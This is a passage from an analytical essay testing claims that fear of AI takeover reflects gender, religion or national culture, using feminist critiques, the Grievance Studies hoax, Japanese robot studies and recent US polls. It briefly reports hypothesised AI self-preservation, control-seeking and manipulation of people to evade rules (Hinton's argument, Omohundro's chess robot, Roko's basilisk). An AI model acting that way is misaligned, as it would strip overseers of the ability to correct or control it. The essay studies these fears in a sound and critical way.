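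Aaronson's Einstein has no lust for power, and Aaronson says such machines would not pursue arbitrary goals. His argument may fail for the reasons Pinker gives, but no theory about male psychology helps identify the flaw.

Machines could also acquire a wish to dominate from human writing, without evolving one. Language models learn from this writing, and a good deal of it is by or about men who wanted to rule. A writer for the magazine DAME (2023) mocks people who brood on robots "who learned to learn from men who fancied themselves kings and captains of industry". The writer considers these robots imaginary and would rather people worked on a "decolonized" AI. But if a model picked up the ambition from its training text, as Radius does in the factory library, people who feared it would not be projecting.

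### Men used to being the cleverest

McCorduck laughingly explains the alarm as clever men feeling threatened by something cleverer, but she also makes a more serious comparison. In 1975 the film critic Laura Mulvey introduced the term "male gaze" for the way most films tell stories from a man's point of view. Women in these films carry meaning rather than make it, and the films soothe men's anxiety about women by keeping them passive and obedient. McCorduck noticed that she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. To the male gaze, she writes, AI is an object, and the thought that it might become an independent subject is frightening because it "threatens male omnipotence, male control".

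This would explain why a man might enjoy a brilliant machine that obeys him and dread an equally brilliant one that does not, but ordinary caution, which anyone can feel, would explain it too. The substitution also proves little, because it is so easy to make. John Bailey got a similar result by replacing "robots" with the name of any minority, and "teenagers" would probably work as well. McCorduck reports that when IBM presented its Watson program as an eager colleague for film-makers at the 2015 Tribeca Film Festival, both the presenter and the audience called it "he". A machine that people welcome as a male colleague isn't obviously in the position of women in the films Mulvey discusses.

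McCorduck says that very few women joined in the alarm. In 2014 Louise Aronson, a doctor who specialises in old age, suggested that robots might make good carers for elderly people. Sherry Turkle wrote to the *New York Times* to object that such robots would only simulate caring. McCorduck also describes the worries of Mary Shaw, a software engineer who thinks that the makers of autonomous cars are moving too quickly from assisting drivers to replacing them. McCorduck herself asks who will get a warning when a learning system becomes harmful. These women worry about machines that people can't properly control, but their concern is with cars and nursing homes rather than the end of the world. Perhaps they have less status to lose, as McCorduck would say, or perhaps a geriatrician and a software engineer simply write about what they know.

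The theory predicts that, among people who have met the same arguments, those who most value being clever will be the most frightened. Pinker, a Harvard professor famous for his books on the mind, fits this poorly, because he knows the arguments well and isn't frightened. One man can't refute a claim about a group, but McCorduck also can't establish it by collecting examples of alarmed men, because she doesn't compare them with the equally privileged men who stayed calm.

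*Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence* (Kielos-Marçal, 2024), a New Statesman essay, moves from individual men to the society they run. Its subheading is "Existential anxiety about AI is just patriarchy's fear of itself." Kielos-Marçal recalls that Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, interviewed Musk about AI in November 2023. Musk talked about killer robots, and Sunak was relieved that the ones he had seen in films had an off switch. She argues that science fiction has shaped ideas about AI more than ideas about any other technology, so it matters who wrote the plots.

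The line about patriarchy could mean two things. Men may expect the machine to behave like a patriarch, which is Pinker's idea with different politics, or they may expect to lose a patriarch's position, which is McCorduck's. Only the first is projection. Kielos-Marçal makes a different and more practical complaint in a passage quoted on Thoresson's blog, in *Why men shouldn’t control artificial intelligence* (2024). When people think of technology as an unstoppable force, they can only adapt to it or predict where it will take them, and they stop asking who is steering it. Asking that could be a good idea even for someone who thinks the danger is real.

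A few months before her essay, a comment in the New Statesman (2023) described effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, as "largely male" and preoccupied with AI turning on its creators. It also explained the movement's reasoning that this event, even if improbable, outweighs other concerns because it would wipe out humanity and every future generation. That reasoning is open to dispute, especially over the source of its numbers, but a woman who accepted the numbers would reach the same conclusion as a man.

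### Woman and machine in *Metropolis*

Pinker's frightening machine behaves like a man, but one of the most famous machines in film looks like a woman. In Fritz Lang's *Metropolis* (1927), workers who live underground keep a city running. An inventor makes a robot look like Maria, a woman the workers trust, and the robot incites them to destroy the city's central machine.

Early critics saw *Metropolis* as a film about class. Huyssen's *The Vamp and the Machine* begins with some of their complaints. The German critic Axel Eggebrecht, for example, thought Lang had distorted the "unshakeable dialectic of the class struggle". Huyssen argues that the film's fear of technology is closely tied to a fear of female sexuality, and that the story is an attempt to resolve both.

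Writing from the period gives some support to this pairing. *Taming the technological shrew* (Hales, 2010) describes how Germans after the First World War faced new technology and newly emancipated women at the same time. Hales argues that part of the backlash was to treat machines as feminine and women as mechanical. She finds this in texts from the Sex Reform movement and in the work of the critic Siegfried Kracauer and the writer Ernst Jünger, and uses it to interpret the robot Maria. Her evidence is better than an interpretation of the film alone, because it shows that people were already making the connection. It doesn't show that the connection is what unsettled people in the cinema, and Eggebrecht, at least, was concerned with something else.

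The false Maria is also unlikely to be the model for the machine in the takeover argument. She is a tool in a quarrel between men, and she is dangerous because people desire and believe her. Omohundro's chess robot would be dangerous even if nobody found it attractive. A man who feared Maria would fear being seduced, or what a seductive woman might lead a crowd to do.

### Whom British newspapers quoted

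Research on recent news coverage has tried to link gender to present-day warnings about AI. In *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horváthová (2025) examines how British newspapers wrote about AI as a threat to human existence in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. She found 423 articles through a keyword search of a newspaper database and removed those that mentioned the subject only incidentally, which left 196 articles from 33 newspapers. She sorted these by features such as length, theme and the newspaper's politics, and chose five for close analysis.

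Horváthová used the linguist Norman Fairclough's three-step method. She looked first at the words and grammar of each article, then at how journalists had produced it and whom they quoted, and finally at how it fitted into wider relations of power. The *Daily Mail* repeated the old uprising story by asking whether people were creating a monster "that will enslave rather than serve us", and the *Independent* reported a statement that compared AI with nuclear war. She found that the articles rarely explained how a catastrophe would happen. They typically quoted an influential person saying that it might, and then turned to jobs, China or the Scottish economy.

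All the sources in the five articles were men from rich Western countries. One of the few women mentioned appeared as the victim of someone who had misused her picture. Horváthová argues that technology is an important source of male power today, and that people should therefore examine the debate about existential risk through a gendered lens.

Her finding is about whom journalists quote, though, and the sources were men whichever side the article took. One of the five, an opinion piece in the *Guardian*, calls the talk of extinction silly and a distraction. Another, by two Oxford professors in the *Times*, argues that humans are still in control. If men dominate both the warnings and the dismissals, their dominance can't explain why some people are afraid and others aren't. It may only reflect whom reporters consult about computers. Testing this would require comparing the number of women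 quoted in articles about AI and extinction with the number quoted in articles on, say, AI and medicine in the same papers.

Horváthová acknowledges that her left-wing politics and her irritation with the media's "distant apocalyptic futures" led her to the topic. She also writes that five articles can't represent the whole debate. Because she chose them for their variety, they can show the range of views newspapers printed, but not how common each view was.

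### Hinton's mothers

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the men those newspapers quoted most, has since called for AI systems with "maternal instincts", a way to survive superintelligence that depends on a female role. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He made the call at the Ai4 conference on 12 August 2025, according to a company's press release, *Hinton Called for Maternal Instincts in AI* (2026).

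A Greek report of the talk, madata.gr's *Ο «νονός» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης προτείνει «μητρικά ένστικτα» για την αποφυγή αφανισμού*, sets out Hinton's reasoning. He expects any intelligent AI that acts on its own to soon adopt two intermediate goals, staying alive and gaining more control. He thinks companies that try to keep such systems submissive will fail, because the systems will be clever enough to get round the rules and will manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby with its mother, so he wants AI that truly cares about people. He thinks most such machines would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die, but he admitted that he didn't know how to build them.

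Pinker suggested that AI might naturally develop along female lines, whereas Hinton thinks it will seek survival and control unless somebody deliberately makes it motherly. Hinton relies on instrumental convergence, so his argument doesn't require AI to have an alpha male's ambition.

Geoffrey Hinton's proposal is hard to fit with McCorduck's theory that men fear AI because they cannot bear to lose control. He is one of the most worried men in the field, but he wants to give up the role of master. According to BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI that it’s our mother*, he told an audience in Toronto in 2026 that technology leaders should stop treating a future superintelligence as an executive assistant. "We need to think of AIs as our mothers and us as the babies," he said. He said the machines would want people to realise their "full but rather limited potential".

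A feminist critic could fairly answer that Hinton has only replaced one kind of female service with another, the secretary with the mother, whose job is to care more about others than about herself. The word "instinct" also leaves out much of what makes mothers look after children. Hinton mentioned social pressure as well as instinct in 2025, and laws, relatives and their own decisions also guide mothers. An engineer who wanted to copy maternal care would have to know which of these influences produce it.

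The comparison has another weakness, unrelated to gender. A baby influences its mother by crying, but she decides how to respond. Real babies also grow up, while humans, the babies in Hinton's comparison, never would. That would be an AI takeover by a kind ruler. Hinton may still be right that it is the best available outcome, and he presents it modestly, as "the best I can do here, so far".

### A parody sent to *Feminist Theory*

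In 2018 Boghossian, Lindsay and Pluckrose, three opponents of feminist and postmodern scholarship, wrote a parody of the thesis that men fear AI because they fear being dominated. They submitted it to the journal *Feminist Theory* under the name of an invented scholar, Stephanie Moore, and later published the text in *Super-Frankenstein and the Masculine Imaginary*, with their own summary and a letter from the journal. The parody was part of a series of hoaxes that they called the Grievance Studies project. They wanted to show that journals would publish dense and incoherent theory if it portrayed whiteness, maleness, science and reason as oppressive.

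The paper borrows the philosopher Luce Irigaray's idea of a "masculine imaginary", a rigid, linear way of thinking that silences women and reaches its height in science. It argues that engineers, most of them men, are building this way of thinking into AI, so a superintelligence would make male domination permanent. On this account, powerful men fear such a machine because they see in it the force that women and people of colour already live under, and so "obtain a first view of what it would mean to be truly subjugated". The paper ends with *Frankenstein*, where the creature becomes violent after his maker abandons him, and concludes that AI research needs less control and more empathy, "fluidity" and feminist theory.

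Some of this is deliberate nonsense, such as the demand that a superintelligence be "fundamentally irrational", but other parts are sensible. The hoaxers cite a real study in *Science*, which found that machine learning picks up stereotypes from ordinary text. They quote Pinker's line about alpha males as an admission from the other side, but elsewhere they wrongly list him among the thinkers "concerned about AI risk". They also summarize the paper as a call to give AI control over humanity, although it rejects the wish for a superintelligent "instrument of 'control'". The imaginary Dr Moore thinks that superintelligence could be an existential risk, so she makes the origin claim without the debunking claim.

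According to the hoaxers, the paper passed its first round of review in July 2018. The journal wrote to them that two experts had found it "a strong piece" and suggested minor revisions. The only reviewer comment the hoaxers reproduce is a request to shorten the paper and follow the journal's house style. They list the paper as still awaiting a decision, so *Feminist Theory* had not accepted it. This account comes from people who hoped to embarrass the journal, but if they reproduced the letter faithfully, it is embarrassing. Reviewers who knew the debate about AI should at least have noticed the mistake about Pinker.

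The episode is still weak evidence about feminist scholarship as a whole, because the hoaxers had no comparison group. They would have needed to send equally bad papers to journals in other fields, and to send *Feminist Theory* bad papers that didn't support its politics. Suppose that reviewers in every discipline accept one bad paper in ten. Someone who submitted twenty would then have an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰). One or two acceptances would look like a scandal in the hoaxer's chosen field, even if it was no worse than the rest.

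The hoax is even weaker evidence about whether the thesis is true. Two reviewers liked a bad argument for it, but people can make bad arguments for true claims. In her essay six years later, Kielos-Marçal argued in earnest for much the same thesis, that patriarchy is afraid of itself. Whether she is right depends on what frightens the people who fear AI, and the hoaxers didn't ask any of them.

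## Religion and national culture as explanations

Critics who explain the fear by class, race or gender mostly compare groups within one society. Other writers explain it by beliefs that a whole society shares, such as the Jewish and Christian expectation that God will end this world, or the Japanese belief that objects can have spirits. If these writers are right, people should be much more afraid of intelligent machines in some countries than in others.

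### Salvation in books about robots

Robert Geraci, the scholar of religion whom Ali criticised for leaving out race, coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a vision of the future that he found in popular science books. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three elements in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: people feel alienated in the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies so that they can live in it.

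He found the same elements in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In their books, people are alienated because the human body learns slowly, forgets and dies. Computers improve exponentially until they far exceed human intelligence. People then copy their minds into machines to live forever in a virtual world, and they bring back the dead by simulating them in enough detail. Technological evolution makes all this inevitable, as God's plan did in the older texts.

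*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) traced how far these ideas had spread. Of the robotics enthusiasts Geraci surveyed, 30% had read at least one of the books, and Kurzweil had spoken to the US Congress in support of a bill on nanotechnology. But at the Carnegie Mellon robotics institute where Moravec had worked, many people told Geraci that they had never discussed the claims before. When the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the claims in 2008, most contributors thought such a future was very distant or impossible.

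This is good evidence that the books had readers, but weaker evidence that religion gave Moravec and Kurzweil their ideas. Nearly all the writers Geraci discusses reject the Jewish and Christian God. They could have absorbed the old pattern from the culture around them, but people can dislike the thought of dying without any religious influence. It would help to know what writers from other religious traditions expect of AI. Geraci made a start with Japan, but said in 2010 that nobody knew how India's religions might affect its robotics.

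### From paradise to catastrophe

Moravec and Kurzweil mostly looked forward to the transformation. Moravec wasn't worried about hostile machines because he thought "antisocial software would sell poorly" and manufacturers would soon stop making it. Since the writers who best fit the religious pattern weren't afraid, the pattern can't by itself explain why other people fear an AI uprising.

A book excerpt in ThePrint argues that Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films are really "eschatological", because they show the end of the old world but not the start of a better one. Warnings of human extinction also leave out the better world. According to the excerpt, believers in a real apocalypse feel the crisis less keenly because they look forward to their redemption. People who had inherited the whole Christian pattern should therefore find some comfort in it, unlike people who expect only extinction.

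The anthropologist Beth Singler sees anxiety as the root of both the hope and the fear, according to Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (2019). One of the two groups she studied was a conference of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. About 60 people attended, most of them young men. One speaker said there was a strong ethical duty to eliminate unpleasant experiences, and the audience discussed a future in which enhanced humans would leave the Earth behind. Singler saw anxiety about present suffering beneath the optimism.

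Her example of despair came from LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence might punish anyone who knew it was possible but didn't help to build it. It might even torture simulated copies of people who had died. Yudkowsky banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage". Some members compared the argument to Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite, and others said they had heard it before in Sunday school.

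Roko's machine resembles a God who judges people and punishes them after death, but it doesn't resemble the machine in the usual argument for an AI takeover. Omohundro's chess robot would try to stay switched on, but it would gain nothing by torturing people who had failed to build it. The most religious idea on the forum therefore does little to explain the more common fear.

In a 2016 survey of LessWrong members, 84% of those who answered the question held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without a religion. Many of those raised in a religion could have kept its way of thinking about the future after losing their faith. To find out whether this matters, researchers would need to know how many equally technical people with a similar upbringing are not afraid of AI. Singler's theory has another difficulty, because if both optimism and despair count as signs of anxiety,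 it is hard to say what the absence of anxiety would look like.

### Thelot's six stages

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026), an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, applies the religious pattern to the people who warn about AI. It divides stories about the end of the world into six stages: the world is in a bad state, a prophet announces what is coming, people suffer, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and a perfect age begins. In the AI version, people lose their jobs, a misaligned superintelligence threatens everyone, and the researcher who works out how to align it is the saviour.

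Thelot has to combine the beliefs of different people to fill all six stages. The optimists promise that technology will free us from our bodies, while the pessimists warn of extinction. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone expects neither the rescue nor the perfect age.

Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". But one of the essay's examples of a rescue is scientists diverting an asteroid at the last second. A warning about an asteroid would fit the six stages equally well whether or not astronomers had calculated its path correctly. Thelot also summarises Bostrom's argument, including the paperclip example, without saying which step is wrong.

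The record of earlier prophecies is a better reason for doubt. Thelot mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions that the end was near. Geraci's *Engineering Prophecies* asks why anyone should believe the latest hopeful version of the apocalypse when no apocalyptic vision has come true so far. He notes that Moravec and Kurzweil answer by pointing to real technological achievements. The record is a good reason to distrust anyone who offers only a revelation and a date, but it counts for less against a forecast that other people can check. Such a list also could not include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it.

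### Why the Japanese are supposed to like robots

Geraci used Japan to show that religion can also make robots welcome. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, priests of Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, often performed a ritual and workers brought flowers. In 1928 a golden automaton built to celebrate the new emperor looked so much like a Buddhist statue that some people prayed to it.

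Joi Ito, a Japanese technology investor who was then the director of the MIT Media Lab, offered the best-known explanation of the difference. *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (Ito, 2018) attributes it to religion and to "industrial-scale slavery". Ito argues that monotheists regard humans as special and entitled to rule over everything else. In Shinto, spirits live in everything, including rocks and tools, so a robot can be a companion. He adds that powerful people in the West have feared being overthrown by the oppressed since mass slavery began, and wonders whether this contributes to their fear of robots. He writes that Japan had "what could be called slavery", but never on an industrial scale.

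As part of his evidence, Ito recalls a meeting in the late 1980s at which a Japanese professor, whose name he has forgotten, showed a picture of a factory robot that wore a cap and had a name. The professor contrasted this with the Luddites, the English workers who smashed looms, and attributed their hostility to the Western dislike of the idea that things have spirits. But Ito also says the looms were eliminating the Luddites' jobs, which would be enough to explain their hostility.

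In the 2006 article *'Rinri'*, Naho Kitano of Waseda University in Tokyo describes how people in Japan used to mark a tool with its owner's name and the date of its first use, which was when they believed its spirit came to life. Some people still take their car to a shrine at New Year to pray that they won't have an accident. In December 2005 the robot company Tmsuk took a humanoid called Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for the safety of robots and the success of the industry.

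Kitano interprets *rinri*, the Japanese word for ethics, literally as the reasonable way to keep order and harmony among people. Everyone is supposed to know their place and behave accordingly. Kitano extends this to robots, arguing that a robot gets its identity from its owner and should respect the owner and behave well if the owner treats it properly.

Ito presents Shinto as an alternative to human mastery, whereas Kitano's robot is more like a loyal servant. Kitano also distinguishes the spirit of a tool from the independent minds of robots in Western science fiction. Belief in such spirits might therefore make people comfortable with a household robot but still leave them afraid of a machine that no longer needed an owner. People who pray for protection from car accidents evidently know that cars can be dangerous, so the belief seems compatible with fear of a machine.

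Japanese fiction doesn't fit a simple contrast either. Astro Boy, the hero of a comic that ran from 1951 to 1981, is a robot whose maker builds him to replace a dead son and then rejects him. He finds a kinder mentor and fights crime, whereas Mary Shelley's creature turns violent after its maker abandons it. In both stories, the maker's cruelty is a danger.

### What comparisons between countries found

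*A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) tested the belief that the Japanese love robots. It found that Japanese participants were significantly more concerned than Dutch and Chinese participants about how robots might affect society.

*The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo on their attitude towards robots* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) compared 467 people from seven countries. The researchers recruited about half at universities and the rest through online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Everyone answered 14 questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about interacting with robots, robots' influence on society, and emotions in dealing with them. A higher score means a more negative attitude.

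| Country | Participants | Share from Aibo communities | Interaction | Social influence | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 59 | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| United Kingdom | 58 | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Japan | 135 | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Germany | 109 | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| China | 44 | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
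| Mexico | 21 | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were worried about the effect of robots on society and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them. The average scores support only part of this conclusion. The Japanese had the most negative score for emotions, but it differed significantly only from the German score. On social influence, the Japanese differed significantly only from the Germans, who were more negative.

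The results fit Ito's explanation less well. Mexico and the United States are both mainly Christian, yet their participants were at opposite ends of the range in attitudes toward interacting with robots and toward robots' social influence. China shares much of Japan's Buddhist and Confucian heritage, but Chinese participants were significantly more negative than Japanese ones about interacting with robots. The Americans, whose history of plantation slavery Ito discusses, were the least negative about interacting with robots.

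The samples make even these comparisons uncertain. Members of the Aibo communities liked robots more than other participants did, and they made up 63% of the American sample but 24% of the Mexican one. Differences between countries remained significant when the researchers accounted for membership, but each country's average still combines members and non-members. Bartneck and colleagues warn against relying on the Mexican sample, which had 21 people.

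People's questionnaire answers can also differ from what they feel. In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) therefore gave staff at one American and one Japanese university both a questionnaire and an implicit association test. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into pairs of categories, on the assumption that they are faster when the pairing feels natural. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots. The Americans said people were more threatening than robots, yet in the test both groups associated weapons more strongly with robots.

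That last result does not necessarily mean that anyone was secretly afraid, because weapons and robots are both machines. Psychologists later gave 669 Japanese and Dutch participants a questionnaire and an association test. This time the Japanese participants were more positive on the questionnaire, but the two countries' association test results again did not differ. The Japanese may simply be more willing to say that they like robots, at least in some studies.

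All these studies measured general unease about robots rather than fear of a takeover. For example, Bartneck's participants answered a question about whether robots would have a bad influence on children. A parent could worry about that a great deal without expecting robots to rule anyone, and someone who enjoys talking to a robot dog could still think that a superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. The data also predate the use of chatbots at home and at work, and Bartneck and colleagues recognised that theirs might be only "a snapshot in time".

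### Other reasons why countries might differ

Workers have less reason to fear a robot if it won't take their jobs. MacDorman and colleagues report that Japanese companies retrained workers when they brought in robots, while American companies more often dismissed them. By 2000 Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. The workers who gave a robot a cap and a name may have been friendly to it because they expected to keep their jobs, whatever they believed about spirits.

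Government policy could have a similar effect. People who trust the state to make companies test their machines, or to support those who lose their jobs, have less to worry about than people who expect no help. The Japanese government has also promoted robots as a growth industry. Kitano reports that the ministry of industry expected a robot market worth 6.2 trillion yen by 2025. This gives the government good reason to encourage the idea that the Japanese have always got on with robots. Sabanovic (2014) notes that the idea of a special Japanese fondness for robots is well established in popular writing, although studies such as Bartneck's challenge it. Kureha (2021) criticises the idea under the name "techno-animism", the belief that the Japanese recognise a soul in artificial objects and therefore feel close to them.

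Income explains Bartneck's results no better than religion does. Mexico was much poorer than the United States and its participants were much more negative, but Chinese and German participants had almost the same scores for interaction even though China was poorer than Germany. Bartneck's team did not record participants' incomes or ask how much they trusted their government. Seven countries are also too few to separate the effects of wealth, trust and religion, since countries differ in all three at once.

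Experience with robots seems to reduce unease. Members of the Aibo communities who had played with the robot dog were less negative about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society than members who had not. However, people who already like robots may be more likely to play with them. Bartneck and colleagues also suggested that the Japanese worried more because they had more exposure to robots and knew their shortcomings. Both could be true if playing with a toy reassures people and news about robots alarms them, but because experience could then explain either more or less worry, the explanation needs a separate test.

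Finally, participants in different countries may have understood the questions differently. Bartneck's team had the original Japanese questionnaire translated into six other languages, translated back and revised until the versions matched. This catches mistakes in wording, but a correctly translated word can still bring different things to mind. The university participants received no definition of "robot", so one person could have been thinking of a factory arm, another of Astro Boy and another of the Terminator.

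## Surveys and experiments on who fears machine takeover

Pollsters can test the distribution claim directly within one country by asking people of every class and race the same question in the same language. McCorduck and Cross supported the claim with examples of famous men. If it holds for the general public, men should worry more than women about a machine takeover, white people more than others, and graduates and high earners more than people with less education or income.

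### Americans and robots before chatbots

The second wave of the Chapman Survey of American Fears asked 1,541 people what frightened them. In *“You’re Fired,” Says the Robot*, the sociologist Paul McClure used the answers to look for "technophobes", his word for people who fear robots, AI and technology they do not understand. According to *People Afraid of Robots* (2017), a Baylor University press release about the study, more than a third of participants fitted the definition. They were more afraid of automation that could put people out of work than of romantic rejection, public speaking or police brutality.

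Other researchers studied a narrower fear, that of autonomous robots and AI, in a national sample of the same size. Using a statistical method that groups people by the pattern of their answers, they placed about 26% in a group with heightened fear. The share of Americans who were afraid was therefore about a quarter or a third, depending on how the researchers decided who counted as afraid.

McClure's technophobes were also much more likely than other people to fear losing their jobs to technology and to have anxiety-related mental health problems. The link with anxiety makes group comparisons harder to interpret, because someone who is anxious in general will probably report more fear of robots, as well as of spiders and aeroplanes. A group with more anxious people would then look especially afraid of robots even if it were only more fearful in general. McClure's definition also covers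 a cashier who is afraid of a self-service till, so it is a poor measure of the fear of machine takeover.

### How the wording changes the answer

Recent polls that asked directly about human survival produced widely different results. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". *AI* (YouGov, 2026) found that 45% of Americans that spring were concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely.

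Part of the gap between the first two results may reflect a real change in opinion, because the news carried many warnings about rogue AI agents over the summer. But agreeing that something "could potentially threaten" humanity is also easier than worrying that it will destroy humanity. The lower figure for "likely" is unsurprising, because people can be concerned about an outcome they consider unlikely.

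Smaller changes of wording seem to matter less. After an early poll, YouGov repeated the question without assuming that AI could end humanity. It also dropped the earlier questions about a pause in AI development, which might have made people gloomier. The results were almost identical, with 18% very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned, while 10% said it was impossible for AI to end humanity. The answers have moved a little over time. YouGov (2025) found 37% concerned in March 2025 and 43% that June.

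Few of the worried voters treat the danger as urgent. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters expected extinction but did not name AI. McCorduck and Cross were writing about people who give speeches and sign open letters, which takes much more conviction than answering a survey. A poll could therefore find concern spread evenly across the population even if nearly all the people who act on it were rich men.

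Extinction is also not quite the same as takeover. Someone who worries that a terrorist will use a chatbot to design a virus fears for human survival without expecting machines to rule anyone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came closer to measuring fear of takeover, and found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But none of these questions separates the uprising of fiction from the takeover that Bostrom described.

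### Concern about extinction by group

Some of the newest polls are little use for testing the distribution claim. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico in September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. (The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says about two-thirds see a moderate risk, which fits these figures if it means moderate or higher.) The Blaze asked Politico about the respondents' demographics but got no reply before its deadline, so it could not report how the answers varied by gender or class. Only paying subscribers can see Jain's figures for separate groups.

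For its spring survey, YouGov questioned 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April 2026. All were panel members who had signed up to take surveys, and YouGov weighted their answers to match the population. Its published tables give the following answers about the end of the human race.

| Group | Respondents | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Not very or not at all concerned | Not sure |
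|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,098 | 18% | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Men | 533 | 16% | 45% | 40% | 16% |
| Women | 565 | 20% | 46% | 35% | 20% |
| White | 722 | 14% | 43% | 41% | 16% |
| Black | 141 | 25% | 45% | 32% | 22% |
| Hispanic | 156 | 27% | 47% | 28% | 26% |
| No degree | 711 | 20% | 46% | 32% | 22% |
| College degree | 387 | 14% | 43% | 48% | 10% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 410 | 22% | 49% | 32% | 20% |
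| $50,000 to $100,000 | 305 | 14% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| $100,000 or more | 254 | 15% | 43% | 46% | 11% |

No privileged group in the table is more worried than its counterpart. The shares who are concerned at all differ by six points at most. The shares who are very concerned differ more, and they are always higher in the less privileged group, contrary to the distribution claim. Black and Hispanic respondents were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be very concerned.

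The samples behind the racial comparison are small. YouGov gives a margin of error of 3.8 points for the whole survey. The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so for the 141 Black respondents it is about 3.8 × √(1,099/141), or 11 points. If the weighting affected every group equally, the 13-point gap between the shares of Hispanic and white respondents who are very concerned has a margin of just under 10 points, and the 11-point gap between Black and white respondents has a margin about as large as the gap itself. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain either gap, but the real differences could be quite small.

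Graduates differed from people without a degree mainly in being more likely to say they were unconcerned. Only 10% of graduates had no opinion, compared with 22% of non-graduates. Among those with an opinion, 47% of graduates and 59% of non-graduates were concerned. By family income, again among those with an opinion, 48% of people with $100,000 or more were concerned, compared with 60% of those with less than $50,000.

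YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) had asked 2,177 people a similar question a few weeks earlier. It asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, so some people may have been thinking of nuclear weapons. The racial gap was much smaller than in the later survey, with 14% of white, 18% of Black and 15% of Hispanic respondents very concerned. People without degrees and people with low incomes were again slightly more likely to be very concerned. Men were also more likely than women to be very concerned, by 16% to 13%, which is the only result in either survey that gives the critics some support.

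Chiang argued that technologists take the strawberry-picking AI seriously while most people find it absurd. In YouGov's summary of the earlier survey, 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned about a technology ending humanity, compared with 41% of all Americans. Slightly more of the technology workers were also unconcerned, because fewer were undecided. Working in the industry doesn't seem to make people much more afraid, but Chiang was writing mainly about founders and executives, and he could still be right about them because they would be a tiny fraction of any such sample.

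These figures do not isolate the effect of any one characteristic. Black and Hispanic Americans have lower incomes on average than white Americans, so income may explain some of the racial gap, or race some of the income gap. YouGov also did not publish a comparison of people who had read the same arguments about AI. Graduates may have read more of these arguments than other people and been reassured by them, or they may be used to technology working out well for them.

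Income is also only a rough guide to class, and British researchers often use social grade instead. *Scary Robots*, a survey of British attitudes for the BBC, divided people into ABC1, who have higher incomes and more education, and C2DE, who have less of both. Social grade is a better guide than income alone, but ABC1 still mixes employers with well-paid employees. The American figures are evidence against a general link between wealth and fear, but they cannot show whether employers are more afraid than their employees.

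### Jobs, bias and AI in general

General attitudes to AI can be a misleading guide to which groups fear extinction. In YouGov's spring survey, 50% of women and 40% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society, but men and women were almost equally concerned about extinction. Among Black respondents, 30% expected a negative effect, compared with 48% of white respondents, yet a larger share of Black respondents were very concerned about extinction.

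People with lower incomes and less education were more worried about AI replacing human jobs. Half of those with family incomes under $50,000 were very concerned, compared with 41% of those with $100,000 or more. Among people without degrees, 48% were very concerned, compared with 40% of graduates. This is roughly what one would expect if people worry most about the losses they could least afford.

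Bias is more interesting, because Crawford's argument that discriminatory software leaves the privileged untouched makes a specific prediction about it. White and wealthy people should put relatively more of their worry into extinction, and everyone else into bias. YouGov asked about both. (It put the question about "societal biases" to a random part of the sample, about 750 people.)

| Group | Very concerned about AI reinforcing societal biases | Very concerned about AI ending the human race |
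|---|---|---|
| White | 37% | 14% |
| Black | 34% | 25% |
| Hispanic | 40% | 27% |
| Under $50,000 | 36% | 22% |
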